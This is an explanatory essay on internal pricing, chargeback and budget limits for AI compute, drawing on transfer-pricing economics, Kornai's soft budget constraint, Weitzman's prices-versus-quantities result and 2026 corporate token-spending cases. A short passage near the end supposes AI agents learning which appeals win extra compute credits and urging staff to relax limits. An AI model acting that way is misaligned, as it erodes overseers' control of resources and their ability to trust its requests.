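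Charging full cost makes more sense when a unit is deciding how many chips the organization should buy for it, because the purchase price can still be avoided. *Capacity Rights and Full-Cost Transfer Pricing* studies divisions that choose their capacity in advance and decide how to use it once they know their needs. In some settings, suitable versions of full-cost pricing lead them to make both decisions efficiently. The case for full cost is weaker when a unit shares chips bought two years earlier for somebody else's project, because that money has already been spent.

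### A supplier that adds its own margin

Some organizations go further and tell the compute office to make a profit. Suppose a product team sells an AI tool, and each hour of customer use takes one chip-hour, which costs the organization 2 dollars to supply. Nobody buys at 10 dollars an hour, and each dollar off the price adds ten hours of use. If the organization set the price to maximize its total profit, it would charge 6 dollars, sell 40 hours and make 160 dollars.

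If the compute office maximizes its own profit, it charges the product team 6 dollars for a chip-hour. The team adds its own margin to that cost, charges customers 8 dollars and sells 20 hours. The office makes a profit of 80 dollars and the team makes 40, for a total of 120. Customers pay more and the organization earns less, because each side ignores how much its margin reduces the other's profit. Economists call this double marginalization.

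Mendelson found that if users can't go elsewhere, such an office also gains by buying few machines and leaving many of them free, because users will pay more when they don't have to wait. In one of his numerical cases, the office builds less than a quarter of the capacity that would be best for the organization. He points out that security and data-sharing requirements keep users from switching to other providers, which adds to the office's market power.

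### Zimmerman's case for charging overhead

Many firms charge full cost despite the arguments against it. One reason, suggested in *The Costs and Benefits of Cost Allocations* (Zimmerman, 1979), is that a fixed charge works like a lump-sum tax, leaving managers less to spend on perks. *Improving Performance Through Cost Allocation* (Cohen and Loeb, 1987) collects the objections that managers may take another job and that such a tax need not be connected to any shared cost.

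Zimmerman's other reason for charging overhead matters more for compute. Heavy use of a shared service delays other users, worsens the service and forces the organization to expand sooner. The cost of these effects is hard to measure, but an overhead charge may be a tolerable proxy for it.

Mendelson's model shows how large the hidden cost can be. He writes the right price as

*p* = *v* × *λ* × d*W*/d*λ*

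where *v* is the cost of an hour's delay to one job, *λ* is the number of jobs that arrive per hour, and *W* is the average time a job takes, including the wait. The last term is the extra time that one more arrival per hour adds to every job. Take a machine that can finish ten jobs an hour on average, with jobs arriving at random, and let an hour's delay cost 10 dollars. With five arrivals an hour, the average job takes 12 minutes, and an additional job costs the other users 2 dollars. With eight arrivals, the figures are 30 minutes and 20 dollars, and with nine, an hour and 90 dollars. So the opportunity cost climbs steeply well before the machine is full.

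Free access leads to overcrowding because users who join the queue consider their own wait but ignore the delay they cause others. Mendelson compares Dartmouth College's computing system, which was free to use, with a similar one at MIT. Dartmouth's processed about 30% more work, but he estimates that its users waited about two and a half times as long. The comparison depends on the assumption that the two systems were alike.

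An overhead charge is better than nothing, but it matches the hidden cost only under certain conditions. *Cost Allocation and Opportunity Costs* (Miller and Buckman, 1987) models a service that turns requests away when it is full. If doubling the capacity roughly doubles its cost, the overhead charge is a good proxy for the average opportunity cost. If there are great economies of scale, the centre does better to charge only the costs that vary with use. The overhead charge works in the first case because a well-run centre keeps buying chips until one more is worth only what it costs, and without economies of scale the cost of one more chip equals the average cost. In the three-unit example, a centre that could add chips for 2 dollars an hour would buy 50 more, serve all 150 requests, and be right to charge 2 dollars.

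The proxy works less well when users wait instead of being turned away. Mendelson proved that, if capacity costs rise in proportion to capacity, a centre with the right capacity and price will run a deficit equal to its users' total delay costs. Users already bear part of the cost by waiting, so a centre that recovers its full cost in money overcharges them.

Gietzmann and Monahan (1993), in *Absorption versus Direct Costing*, tested the overhead charge by simulating a factory that receives random orders of varying profitability and must decide which to accept. A rule that ignored overhead accepted too many of the less profitable orders in 40 of 41 periods. A rule that added a share of the factory's fixed cost, set at 2, accepted too many in five periods and too few in another five, and earned more overall. When the fixed cost was raised to 3.5, the overhead rule rejected so many orders that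 it earned less than the rule without overhead. The best policy was the same in both cases, because money already spent doesn't affect which orders are worth accepting. Zimmerman's proxy had worked in the first case because the fixed cost happened to be about the right size.

For compute, the defence is strongest when the centre can add chips quickly at a steady cost. Magee's *Capacity Cost and Capacity Allocation* gives a related result for a firm that buys capacity and then considers a series of proposals for using it. Under certain conditions, the loss from pricing at sunk cost shrinks towards zero as the number of proposals grows. But an organization that orders chips two or three years ahead can be badly wrong about demand when they arrive. In the example, the right price during the shortage is 6 dollars and the overhead charge is 2, so the charge is too low by two thirds.

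### Finding a price that depends on private values

The centre could set the price at 6 dollars only because the table listed what a chip was worth to B, which is normally B's private information. *Pricing Computer Services Under Alternative Control Structures* found that charging the marginal cost of capacity is often optimal, and better than recovering costs or running the supplier for profit, but only when users have no private information. A centre with a fixed stock has to ask its units what their work is worth or find the price by trial and error.

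If it asks, B has a reason to lie. Suppose B says that its chips are worth 4.10 dollars instead of 6. That still puts it ahead of C, so it gets the same 40 chips, but the centre now sets the price at 4.10 and B saves 76 dollars an hour. The chips go to the right units in this case, but the centre comes away believing that another chip would be worth only 4.10 dollars, and may order too few. (Some payment rules remove the reason to lie by making what a unit pays independent of its own report.)

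The other route, which Mendelson proposes, is to set a price, wait for use to settle, and measure the delay. The price plus the cost of the wait shows how much users value their last job. If this value is well above the delay cost that the last job creates for everyone, the centre lowers the price; if it is well below, the centre raises it. In the three-unit example, the centre need only count requests. It would find 150 requests at 2 dollars, 110 at 5 dollars and 60 at 7 dollars, and choose a price of 6 dollars.

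Units can manipulate the search too. When the price reaches 5 dollars, B can ask for 40 chips instead of 50. Requests then add up to 100, the centre stops raising the price, and B gets the same 40 chips it would have got anyway but pays 40 dollars an hour less. A division that uses 40% of the stock can move the price a great deal this way, while one small team among hundreds would hardly move it and so has little to gain from understating its demand. The search also takes time, and the units' work may change before their use settles.

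### What a price does to inflated requests

B's tricks involve understating its needs, whereas the quota rules gave units a reason to overstate them. A price makes exaggeration expensive. C doubled its request under proportional rationing because the extra 40 chips cost it nothing; at 6 dollars an hour each, they would add 240 dollars an hour to its bill. At that price, A also gives up its spare chip, which is worth only 0.9 dollars to it on average. If the price equals the chip's value elsewhere, the unit faces the same choice as the centre. The charge has to apply to every chip a unit reserves, including idle ones, or padding a booking is still free.

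All this depends on the weight *w* that a unit gives to a dollar of charges compared with a dollar of results. The unit keeps the spare chip if 0.9 is greater than 6 × *w*. A manager who treats the budget as their own money has a *w* of 1 and returns the chip. If the centre usually covers overspending, *w* might be 0.1, so the manager treats the price as 60 cents and keeps the chip. Mendelson warned that prices are hard to use in universities and research institutes, partly because users there often pay with "funny money", budgets that can only be spent on computing. For an AI unit, *w* may be zero. How strongly real units respond to charges is an empirical question.

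A unit can also give too much weight to the charge. If a manager's bonus falls by the full cost of the chips but rises by only half the value of the results, the manager will turn down chips worth up to twice their price. Magee (1988), in *Variable Cost Allocation in a Principal/Agent Model*, showed that when managers have private information about how useful a resource is, the usual practice of charging them more for using more may be inefficient. In some circumstances, the organization does best to pay them more for using more.

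## Does billing units for compute change what they use?

An organization can bill its units for compute without taking money from them. Under *showback*, a unit sees what its use cost, but the expense stays in a central budget. Under *chargeback*, the unit pays from its own budget. The FinOps Foundation, a membership body for people who manage technology spending, uses the terms this way.

At a price of 6 dollars an hour, unit A gives up its spare chip once its manager gives a dollar of charges at least as much weight as 15 cents' worth of results. Showback might be enough if the manager dislikes looking wasteful or has to explain the charges to a superior. Chargeback adds another reason to give up the chip, because the unit may be able to spend the money on something else.

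### From a usage log to a bill

The centre first has to meter use, recording which chips each job reserved and for how long. It then needs a tag on every job that names the unit and project responsible, since a job without a tag has no obvious payer. Multiplying the metered use by a rate gives each unit's direct cost. (How to set the rate is the subject of the previous section.)

Shared costs are harder to bill. Suppose A uses 60 chips, B uses 40 and C uses none, but all three keep data on a storage system that costs 60 dollars an hour. If the centre divides this cost in proportion to chips, A pays 36 dollars, B pays 24 and C pays nothing. If it divides the cost equally, each pays 20. A and B will argue for equal shares and C for shares based on chips, but neither method takes account of how much storage each unit uses.

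Showback can stop at this point, but chargeback also has to agree with the organization's official accounts. The FinOps Foundation's *Invoicing & Chargeback* describes what that involves when the compute comes from a cloud provider. The provider's invoice usually arrives 3 to 12 days after the month ends. The accountants may want to close their books by then, so they enter an estimate and correct it later. They also have to decide who gets the bulk discounts, which sometimes go to whichever team signed the contract. In the guide's worked example, a finance department uses 200,000 dollars of cloud services but only 180,000 reaches its ledger, so the other 20,000 has to go in another budget.

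Researchers interviewed practitioners in March and April 2026 for the FinOps Foundation's *How FinOps & ITFM Are Intersecting* (2026). Typically, one team designed the rule that connects use to units, while IT finance staff posted the charges. In one organization, two versions of the same income statement disagreed for several months before anyone discovered that the two groups were categorizing the same costs differently.

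All this takes effort, and the Foundation does not treat chargeback as the more advanced method. Official charges may not be worth the trouble if the costs fall on one cost centre, or on a few that are easy to tell apart.

### Information and charges at Yale

The best controlled comparison of information with real charges comes from energy use. Yale University piloted an internal carbon charge in 2015–16, and Kenneth Gillingham, Stefano Carattini and Daniel Esty described the results in *Nature* in 2017. Yale divided twenty buildings among four schemes, using a price of 40 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. One group received only information, while the other three also faced a charge and differed in how the university returned the money.

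Some managers responded by paying more upfront for occupancy sensors, thermal window shades or LED bulbs, according to the Electrochemical Society's *To Cut Power Use, Put a Price Tag on Carbon*. The researchers concluded that the way the university distributed the revenue affected how well a scheme worked, and that a charge works better when people think its rules are fair. Gillingham also credited clear communication, including monthly progress reports. Esty told the Yale Daily News that the results were "strong, robust" evidence that people work to reduce a harm when they have to pay for it. Yale later launched a campus-wide charge.

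That is encouraging, but with twenty buildings in four groups, each group had only about five, so a broken boiler or a new laboratory could noticeably shift its average. The charged buildings also got regular reports, and a manager who never read them would hardly have noticed the charge. The comparison is therefore between information alone and information combined with a charge.

Energy differs from a fixed stock of chips in a more basic way. When a building uses less electricity, the university's total use falls, but when one unit returns a chip during a shortage, another uses it and total use stays the same. A charge for compute is supposed to move chips to better work, and the Yale pilot did not test whether a price does that.

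### What companies report

Microsoft's internal accounting for its online services is one of the more detailed cases from computing. Data Center Knowledge describes how the company replaced a method based on IT staff numbers with one based on use. Its accountants set rates for data centres, networks and other services, and applied them to each department's computing capacity, network traffic and support tickets. Every team received an itemized monthly bill, with more than 200 online services covered in all. Charlie McNerney, the manager who led the change, said that "low utilization rates now get noticed" and that the bills would change a great deal of behaviour. He had an obvious stake in the project, and the article gives no figures for use before and after the change.

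Microsoft also chose to make its prices less exact by setting regional rates for groups of data centres instead of a rate for each one. Its newest data centres used power more efficiently, and with separate rates, teams might have crowded into the cheapest ones. The regional rates protected the busy sites but weakened the incentive to move work to the more efficient ones.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many organizations use each method. In its *Finops Microsurvey 2023* (2023), CNCF asked how organizations tracked the cost of Kubernetes, a system for running many programs on shared machines. It found that 19% had accurate showback, 2% had chargeback, 40% relied on estimates and 38% did no monitoring. CloudZero (2026), which sells software for managing cloud costs, found chargeback at 64% of the organizations it surveyed. The surveys were a few years apart and had different respondents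 and questions, but part of the gap is probably because a shared machine's cost is hard to divide among the programs on it.

The FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026) had 1,192 respondents but does not report separate figures for showback and chargeback. It found that 98% of respondents now manage AI spending, up from 31% two years earlier, and that they find AI costs harder to allocate to business units than ordinary infrastructure costs. The Foundation's 2024 survey was open to anyone working in the field, without payment, and the people who respond tend to work at organizations that already employ someone to monitor spending. Nearly half of the 2026 respondents were at large enterprises, and in the FinOps Foundation's *State Of FinOps* (2025), 31% came from organizations spending more than 50 million dollars a year on public cloud. Other organizations are presumably less likely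 to bill their units for compute.

CloudZero reports that adoption of chargeback rose from 45% to 64% in a year, while cloud costs at the median company rose from 20% to 35% of revenue. These figures provide no evidence that wider chargeback holds down total spending, though chargeback may not have caused the increase. CloudZero suspects AI spending did, did not adjust for companies' growth, and warns against reading the correlation as causation. Companies with rising costs also have more reason to start charging their units.

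### Token leaderboards and token limits

Companies' spending on AI tools in 2026 shows what happens when employees can see how much they use but have the wrong incentive. AI providers charge by the *token*, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. Most companies buy tokens from outside providers, so heavy use increases the company's bill without necessarily leaving less for other units.

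At first, several companies encouraged heavy use, a trend called "tokenmaxxing". Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used, and Meta counted AI use in performance reviews, according to Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026). A Meta employee also built a token leaderboard for colleagues, then took it down two days after the press reported on it, according to Fortune (April 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that produce the tokens, said that something was wrong if an engineer paid 500,000 dollars wasn't using 250,000 dollars' worth of tokens, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026).

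A leaderboard shows people much the same number as a showback report. Ranking employees by that number made high consumption an achievement, so they could gain by using more even if the extra work was worthless. In the spare-chip example, this is like giving A's manager a small prize for every dollar on the bill, in which case showback would make A keep more chips.

Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told the Associated Press for the ABC story that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At 200 dollars a month per developer, a company with 20,000 developers pays 4 million dollars a month. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Bain had found that the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while token use grew by 450%. Those figures imply that spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level despite the lower price.

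Meta told about 6,000 employees in a June 2026 memo that internal AI use was on track to cost billions of dollars that year. Individuals and teams had been unable to see or control their own consumption, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*. Meta had therefore been encouraging use without giving employees the information that showback provides. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) says the memo's remedies include real-time tracking, budgets, spending limits and alerts for sudden jumps. Meta plans to introduce the budgets and allocations from 2027.

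Other companies went straight to limits. Tilo (2026), in *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*, relays a Bloomberg report that Apple cut the daily limit for some engineers to 200 dollars in October and plans limits as low as 25 dollars for some teams. Employees who need more must ask senior leaders. Uber set a monthly limit of 1,500 dollars. These limits are quotas expressed in dollars. An engineer with a limit of 200 dollars a day gets no reward for spending 100 instead of 150, while a charge would apply to every dollar.

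Accenture's scheme is closer to chargeback. The firm pays for 29 dollars of Claude use per employee a month from central funds, and projects pay for the rest (Stan, 2026, *Accenture caps staff Claude spending at $29 a month*). Cox (2026) reported in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* that some employees had been spending as much as 1,000 dollars a month and began looking for ways to keep their access. Accenture disputes that it imposed a firm limit. It told Forbes that the 29 dollars illustrated one part of its funding approach (quoted in Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*).

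Only Uber has published much about what happened next. Its technology chief said in April that the company had already used up its AI budget for 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* that by late August, weekly requests by AI agents had grown to 9.4 times their February level, yet total AI spending had been stable since April. With the same model, 1,000 requests cost nearly 34% less than at the April peak.

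Uber's engineers can now see the running cost of a session in their terminals, an immediate form of showback. But Uber also sent simple tasks to cheaper models, shortened the longest sessions, and stored prompts for an hour instead of five minutes so that engineers returning from a break could reuse them. Because these changes came together, nobody can say how much the display contributed to the savings. Several of the savings came from central engineering decisions that an individual engineer might never have made, even with a clear view of the costs.

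### Objections to billing

The most common practical complaint about billing is that it causes disputes. Any way of dividing a shared cost leaves some units worse off, and managers who are contesting a storage charge aren't focused on reducing idle chip time. Practitioners interviewed by the FinOps Foundation reported fewer such disputes where the teams responsible had agreed on their process in advance. It can also help to show units their costs for a few months before charging them, a practice called showback, because they find metering errors before any money depends on them.

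Charging may also discourage experiments. The software developer Hassan El Mghari told the Associated Press that companies do better to teach employees how to use AI and then let them use as much as they need. That is reasonable when the extra use costs little, but in a shortage it leaves less for others. At 6 dollars a chip, C would run nothing and would never make the discovery that raises the value of its work to 20 dollars. The centre could take five chips from B and give them to C for free. The organization would lose 10 dollars an hour in work, a modest amount for finding out whether C's idea is any good. Accenture similarly combines central funding with project charges, though 29 dollars a month doesn't allow much experimentation.

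Billing also leads units to shift costs to resources they aren't billed for. A team that pays for chips but not for its engineers' time may have an engineer spend a week saving 100 dollars of computing. AI costs are easier to shift. An executive at one very large company told the Foundation's interviewers that some token costs are included in ordinary software licences, whose fees don't separate out the AI use. A team charged for the tokens it buys directly could lower its bill by switching to the licensed tool, even if the company's total cost rose. The remedy is to meter those tools too, or at least to check total spending before crediting the team with savings.

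Many managers and engineers have little to gain from a smaller bill. One respondent to the Foundation's 2026 survey asked how to give developers credit for preventing a cost, since "once you fix it, it's gone". Members have suggested counting such work in performance reviews and lowering the charges of teams that do it well. Either would make units care more about their bills. But a low bill can also mean that a unit has stopped doing useful work. Faros AI, a software company quoted by Tilo, notes that high spending may come from complex work, repeated failures or needlessly expensive models, and the total on the bill doesn't show which.

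Deciding who should see the bill is harder when the units using compute are AI agents. According to *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026), agents account for more than 70% of the code changes submitted at Uber, and the running cost appears on the engineers' screens. An engineer who sees the cost can stop an expensive session, but the agent can't take the cost into account unless it receives the figure too.

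## When do budgets fail to restrain requests?

A charge or a spending limit restrains a unit only if the unit expects the centre to enforce it. A *soft budget constraint* is a limit that the unit expects the centre to relax if the unit overspends. The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why state-owned firms in socialist economies, which had budgets and paid prices, still wanted more of almost everything than the economy could supply.

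### What firms expect and what managers want

Kornai (1979), in *Resource constrained versus demand constrained systems*, argued that a state firm's demand becomes "almost insatiable" because the state covers its losses almost automatically. He blamed chronic shortages mainly on "investment hunger", caused by an irresistible drive to expand. He thus claimed both that firms expect the state to cover their losses and that their managers want to expand.

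The expectation works like a discount. In *The soft budget constraint* (1986), Kornai made softness depend on how likely the firm thinks it is that somebody else will cover its overspending. Call this probability *q*. If chips cost 6 dollars an hour, a unit that has used up its budget expects to pay 6 × (1 − *q*) for another one. In the example of the three units, requests grow as follows:

| Expected chance of rescue | Price the units expect to pay (dollars an hour) | Chips requested |
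|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | up to 110 |
| 1/2 | 3.00 | 150 |
| 9/10 | 0.60 | 180 |

The last row includes A's 30 minor experiments, worth 1 dollar a chip. The official price is 6 dollars in every row, so a centre that looked only at its price list would not see why requests had risen.

A unit that is certain the centre will cover its overspending faces a price of zero, but it still asks only for the chips it has some use for. Its demand has no internal limit only if its managers also want the unit to grow, so that they always have another project ready. The two causes need different remedies. If the centre enforces the budget, managers who want bigger units will still ask for chips, though at full price. If it stops rewarding size but keeps covering overspending, managers will have fewer pet projects but still pay 60 cents for a 6-dollar chip.

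Rescues do not always raise demand, either. *The Kornai effect and soft budget constraints* (1995) derives conditions under which they do, for subsidy rates that are fixed, random, or random and influenced by the firm. The form of the rescue clearly matters in the example. If the centre pays half of C's bill, C's price falls to 3 dollars and it takes all 40 chips. If the centre gives C a flat 100 dollars an hour instead, an extra chip still costs C 6 dollars and is still worth only 4, so C has no reason to buy it. (If the 100 dollars came as credits, C would spend them on chips anyway, because credits buy nothing else.)

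Some economists think Kornai's account puts too much weight on incentives. *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* argues that soft budgets are a result of socialism's problems rather than their root, and that the deeper difficulty is how little planners can know without markets. A centre that can't tell what a unit's work is worth can't tell which overspending to cover, even if it has promised to be strict.

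### Why a centre finishes projects it would have refused

Most early explanations of rescues were political. For example, a government might keep a failing factory open to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a funder who cares only about money can also end up rescuing a failing project.

Suppose a good project costs 1 and returns 1.5 after one stage. A bad project also costs 1, but it produces nothing in the first stage and needs another 1 to return 1.2. The team knows which kind it has, but the centre finds out only after committing the first 1. The centre keeps the financial return, while the team gains reputation and experience if it finishes the project and loses a little if the centre stops it.

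| Project | Centre's gain | Team's private gain |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bad, stopped after one stage | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Bad, finished | −0.8 | 0.3 |

If the centre knew at the start that a project was bad, it would refuse, because it would be spending 2 for a return of 1.2. By the end of the first stage, it has already spent 1 and can't recover it. Spending another 1 now brings in 1.2, so finishing the project cuts the centre's loss from 1 to 0.8. The team applies because it can foresee this. If it expected the centre to stop the project, it would not apply, and the centre would lose nothing.

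With eight good projects and two bad ones, the centre gains 4 from the good ones and loses 1.6 on the bad ones, for a net gain of 2.4. With six good and four bad, it loses 0.2 overall and would do better to fund none of them, which would leave the good projects without funding too.

A centre that cares about its teams finds it even harder to refuse. Suppose finishing a bad project costs another 1 and brings in only 0.8. A funder interested only in the return would refuse, but a centre that also counts the team's benefit of 0.3 sees a total benefit of 1.1 and pays.

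### Splitting the funds

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to divide the money between two funders, so that the one who starts a project can't finish it alone. This works because the first funder can improve a bad project's chances by supervising it, but the second can't see how much supervision the project has had.

Suppose a finished bad project is worth 3 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and supervising it well enough to succeed with probability *a* costs 1.875 × *a*². A single funder chooses *a* to maximize 3*a* − 1.875*a*², which gives *a* = 0.8. The expected return is then 2.4 and supervision costs 1.2, so the net return is 1.2, as shown in the table.

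Suppose the second stage has to come from another funder, who wants to get back 1 on average. If that funder believes the chance of success is 0.8, it asks for 1.25 if the project succeeds. This leaves the first funder 1.75 out of the 3, so it supervises less, and the chance of success falls to 0.47. The second funder anticipates this and asks for 2.14 instead. The first funder's share then drops to 0.86 and the chance of success to 0.23. The second funder would now need 4.38, but the project can return at most 3. They can't agree, the project stops, and a team with a bad project has no reason to apply. Adding a second funder can also prevent rescues because two parties have to agree, where one could decide alone.

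However, the two funders have to be actually separate. If one organization owns both pools of chips and its chief executive can merge them when a project runs short, the teams will expect the chief executive to do so.

### Promising in advance, and stopping early

A centre could instead announce that it never funds a second stage. But when a bad project comes back, the centre gains 0.2 by breaking its rule and the team gains too, so neither wants the rule enforced. Dewatripont and Maskin therefore assume that the parties can always renegotiate such a rule. To make the rule credible, the centre has to make a rescue less attractive to itself. It could promise the next quarter's chips to another unit, so that it would have to take them from that unit to rescue the project.

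The centre can also review the project earlier. Finishing a bad project is worthwhile only when the remaining cost is below 1.2, which happens once the centre has spent more than 0.8 of the total 2. At a review after 0.5, the centre would still have to spend 1.5 to get 1.2, so stopping would be in its own interest. An early review helps only if reviewers can recognize a bad project by then.

### The good projects that a hard limit loses

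Dewatripont and Maskin also consider a very profitable project that takes two stages and looks just like a bad one halfway through. Capable teams can choose between this project and the quick one, while other teams have only bad projects.

Suppose the slow, profitable project costs 2 and returns 4. If eight capable teams choose it and the centre funds the second stage of every project, they produce a gain of 16. Two bad projects lose at most 4 in total, so the centre still gains at least 12. If the centre refuses to fund any second stage, the capable teams choose quick projects, the bad teams stay away, and the gain is 4.

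Each policy can confirm the beliefs behind it. If funders assume that any project asking for more money is bad, capable teams avoid projects that will need more, which makes the assumption true. Capable teams do propose such projects when funders assume that most of them are good. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this might help explain why German and Japanese companies, which relied more on large banks, seemed less preoccupied with short-term returns than British and American ones, although they call their model highly stylized. Whether a hard limit is better than a soft one depends on how many bad projects there are and how much the slow, good ones are worth.

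### Evidence from Hungarian state firms

In 1968, Hungary gave its state firms more independence and intended profit to guide them. In *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, Kornai and Matits (1984) tested whether it did, using the accounts of all state-owned firms (1,636 in 1980) from 1975 to 1980. For each firm, they calculated an "original" profit by adding back the taxes it had paid that year and subtracting its subsidies, then compared this with the profit left after the state's intervention.

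| Measure, 1980 | Original profit | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Firms making a loss | 24.02% | 0.18% |
| Firms with profits above 30% of their assets | 168 | 8 |

The correlation between a firm's profitability before and after redistribution was 0.22 across the economy and about zero in industry. Subsidies totaled 1.09 times the firms' combined original profit, and taxes totaled 1.28 times. A finance ministry study counted 228 separate taxes, subsidies and other measures that affected profits. Loss-making firms paid their workers "profit shares".

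Losing money rarely threatened a firm's existence. More than a fifth of the firms had a persistently negative original profit, but the state closed or merged only 6.5% in five years, and mostly not the weakest. In light industry, the firms it closed or merged after 1978 had earned an average of 21.5% on their assets in 1978, compared with 8.8% for the firms that survived throughout. Kornai and Matits had expected budgets to have hardened somewhat since 1968 but found no sign of this. The stricter financial conditions that officials announced in the late 1970s made no visible difference in 1980.

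The evidence on investment is less clear. Kornai and Matits report that a firm's investment did not depend on its earlier profits. That holds for original profit, where the correlations are all close to zero. But for profit after redistribution, some correlations reach 0.30, which is hard to attribute to chance with so many firms. Firms apparently invested somewhat more when the state left them more money, whether or not they had earned it.

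These figures show that Hungarian firms had good reason to expect a rescue, but not how much more the firms asked for as a result, or whether their managers wanted growth for its own sake. Some subsidies were not rescues, because the state fixed some prices below cost and compensated the producers. Kornai and Matits stress that original profit is not a measure of efficiency. The study has no comparison group with hard budgets, but state farms come close. The state redistributed little of these farms' income, and the correlation between their profitability before and after redistribution was 0.73. They also worked alongside cooperatives and private plots that depended on profit.

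### Training runs that ask for more chips

Kornai (2014), in *The soft budget constraint*, argues that the problem can appear in many kinds of organization, not only in loss-making socialist firms. Applying the idea to compute is still an inference, since neither his evidence nor the refinancing model concerns processors.

A large training run fits the model well. The team asks for a month of chips, and when it ends the AI model isn't finished but would be useful after another month. The centre then compares only the cost of the second month with the value of a finished model, because the first month is already spent. A team that knows this can win approval by underestimating how long the run will take, then ask for more time later. This is the opposite of walltime padding.

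The centre will find it harder to refuse the second month if it values the chips at accounting cost. Suppose a run needs another 100,000 chip-hours to produce a model worth 400,000 dollars. At an accounting cost of 2 dollars a chip-hour, finishing costs 200,000 dollars and seems worthwhile. But if B could use the same chips for work worth 6 dollars a chip-hour, finishing means giving up 600,000 dollars' worth of other work, and the centre should stop the run. A shortage therefore makes refusal more credible, provided the centre knows what the chips are worth elsewhere. Training programs also save their progress at intervals, so the centre can pause a run until chips are cheaper without writing off what it has spent.

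Appeals for extra credits can also weaken budgets. Dewatripont and Maskin remark that a central government's budgets are soft because it has too much ready money and can print more to refinance projects. A centre can likewise issue more credits, but this doesn't add any chips. Suppose three units get 200 credits an hour each and spend them all on a shared pool of 100 chips. The clearing price is 6 credits, and each unit gets 33.3 chips. If one unit overspends and the centre grants it another 120 credits, the price rises to 7.20. That unit now gets 44.4 chips and the others get 27.8 each. The centre's accounts record no cost, because the extra chips come from the two units that kept to their budgets.

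Those units are likely to appeal next time. Kornai and Matits describe softness as an expectation that forms through long, shared experience, so one refusal won't harden a budget that the centre has relaxed for years, and one exception won't necessarily soften a strict budget. They list ways to soften a budget besides direct subsidies, including tax exemptions, lenient loans, and official prices that rise with a firm's costs. A centre that never grants extra credits can still soften a budget by exempting a project from charges, or by lending it next quarter's credits and not collecting the debt.

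Employees may expect their company to relax its limits on AI spending. At Apple, senior leaders hear appeals against the daily limit, so its firmness depends on how they decide them. Uber kept spending after its 2026 AI budget ran out, so it relaxed that limit at least once, though this doesn't show that its engineers had expected it to.

An AI unit could quickly come to expect extra credits. An agent can write an appeal in seconds, and if it can read the record of earlier appeals, it can learn which arguments succeeded. An instruction to find the best model design also creates demand for compute, much as a manager's wish to expand does, because there is always another experiment to try. The centre can leave the decision to software that cannot grant extra credits, but this makes the limit firmer only if the staff who can override the software also refuse when an agent tells them its run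 is nearly finished.

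## When is a price better than a quota?

A centre that enforces its budgets must still choose whether to fix the price of a chip or the number of chips each unit gets. If the centre had complete knowledge, the choice would make no difference. Suppose a unit's 40th chip is worth 6 dollars an hour to it and costs the organization the same to supply. The centre can grant 40 chips or charge 6 dollars an hour for each chip, and the unit uses 40 either way. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) asked which choice does less damage when the centre must fix one of them in advance and can't change it for a while. His main case is a firm producing for a planner, but he notes that the reasoning also applies to a scarce good shared among users.

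### One unit and one shock

Suppose a unit that has *q* chips values one more at *a* + *e* − *bq*, where *b* is how fast that value falls as the unit gets more chips, and *e* is a shock, zero on average, that only the unit sees. Supplying one more chip costs the organization *c* + *dq*, so *d* is how fast that cost rises.

The best quota sets average marginal value equal to marginal cost, which gives *Q* = (*a* − *c*)/(*b* + *d*). The matching price is *c* + *dQ*. At that price the unit adds chips until the last one is worth exactly its price, so it takes *Q* + *e*/*b*.

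If the unit takes *x* chips more than *Q*, the organization gains the value of those chips minus their cost:

*ex* − (*b* + *d*)*x*²/2

Putting in *x* = *e*/*b* and averaging over the shock gives the expected advantage of the price over the quota:

var(*e*) × (*b* − *d*)/(2*b*²)

Here var(*e*) is the variance of the shock, the average of its square. Ideally, the unit would respond to the shock by changing its compute use by *e*/(*b* + *d*). Under a quota its use doesn't change, and under a price it changes by *e*/*b*, which is too much. The price is better when *b* is greater than *d*, because its error is then smaller than the quota's.

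In this example, *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.10, and the shock is 2 dollars up or down with equal probability. In both columns below, the best quota is 40 chips and the matching price is 6 dollars. At that price, the unit takes 60 chips in a good week and 20 in a bad one.

| Effect of using the price (dollars an hour) | Cost rises slowly (*c* = 4, *d* = 0.05) | Cost rises quickly (*c* = 0, *d* = 0.15) |
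|---|---|---|
| Good week: value of 20 more chips | 140 | 140 |
| Good week: cost of 20 more chips | 130 | 150 |
| Bad week: value lost on 20 fewer chips | 100 | 100 |
| Bad week: cost saved on 20 fewer chips | 110 | 90 |
| Gain over the quota in either week | 10 | −10 |

Uncertainty about the centre's own costs does not appear in the formula because it hurts both methods equally, as long as it is unrelated to the unit's shock.

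One of the two kinds of mistake is worse than the other. When *b* is very large, the unit takes nearly the same number of chips under either rule, so the choice between them matters little. When *b* is close to zero, a slightly wrong price causes a huge error in the number of chips taken. Suppose a job needs 64 chips and is worth $6.10 per chip. The unit takes all 64 at a price of $6 and none at $6.20. Weitzman concluded that planners who are unsure of the slopes will often prefer quantities because they are safer. In the left-hand column, the price loses its whole advantage if the unit is equally likely to react twice as strongly as the centre expects or not at all.

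### What the slopes mean for compute

If the centre can rent any number of chips outside at a steady rate, *d* is zero, and charging the market price is better than any quota. If it can rent a few chips easily but must interrupt other work to free up more, *d* is moderate. If its stock is fixed, *d* is very large once every chip is in use, because nobody can supply another at any price. The slope *d* also depends on how far ahead the centre is planning, since it can't add chips this afternoon but can order more over two or three years.

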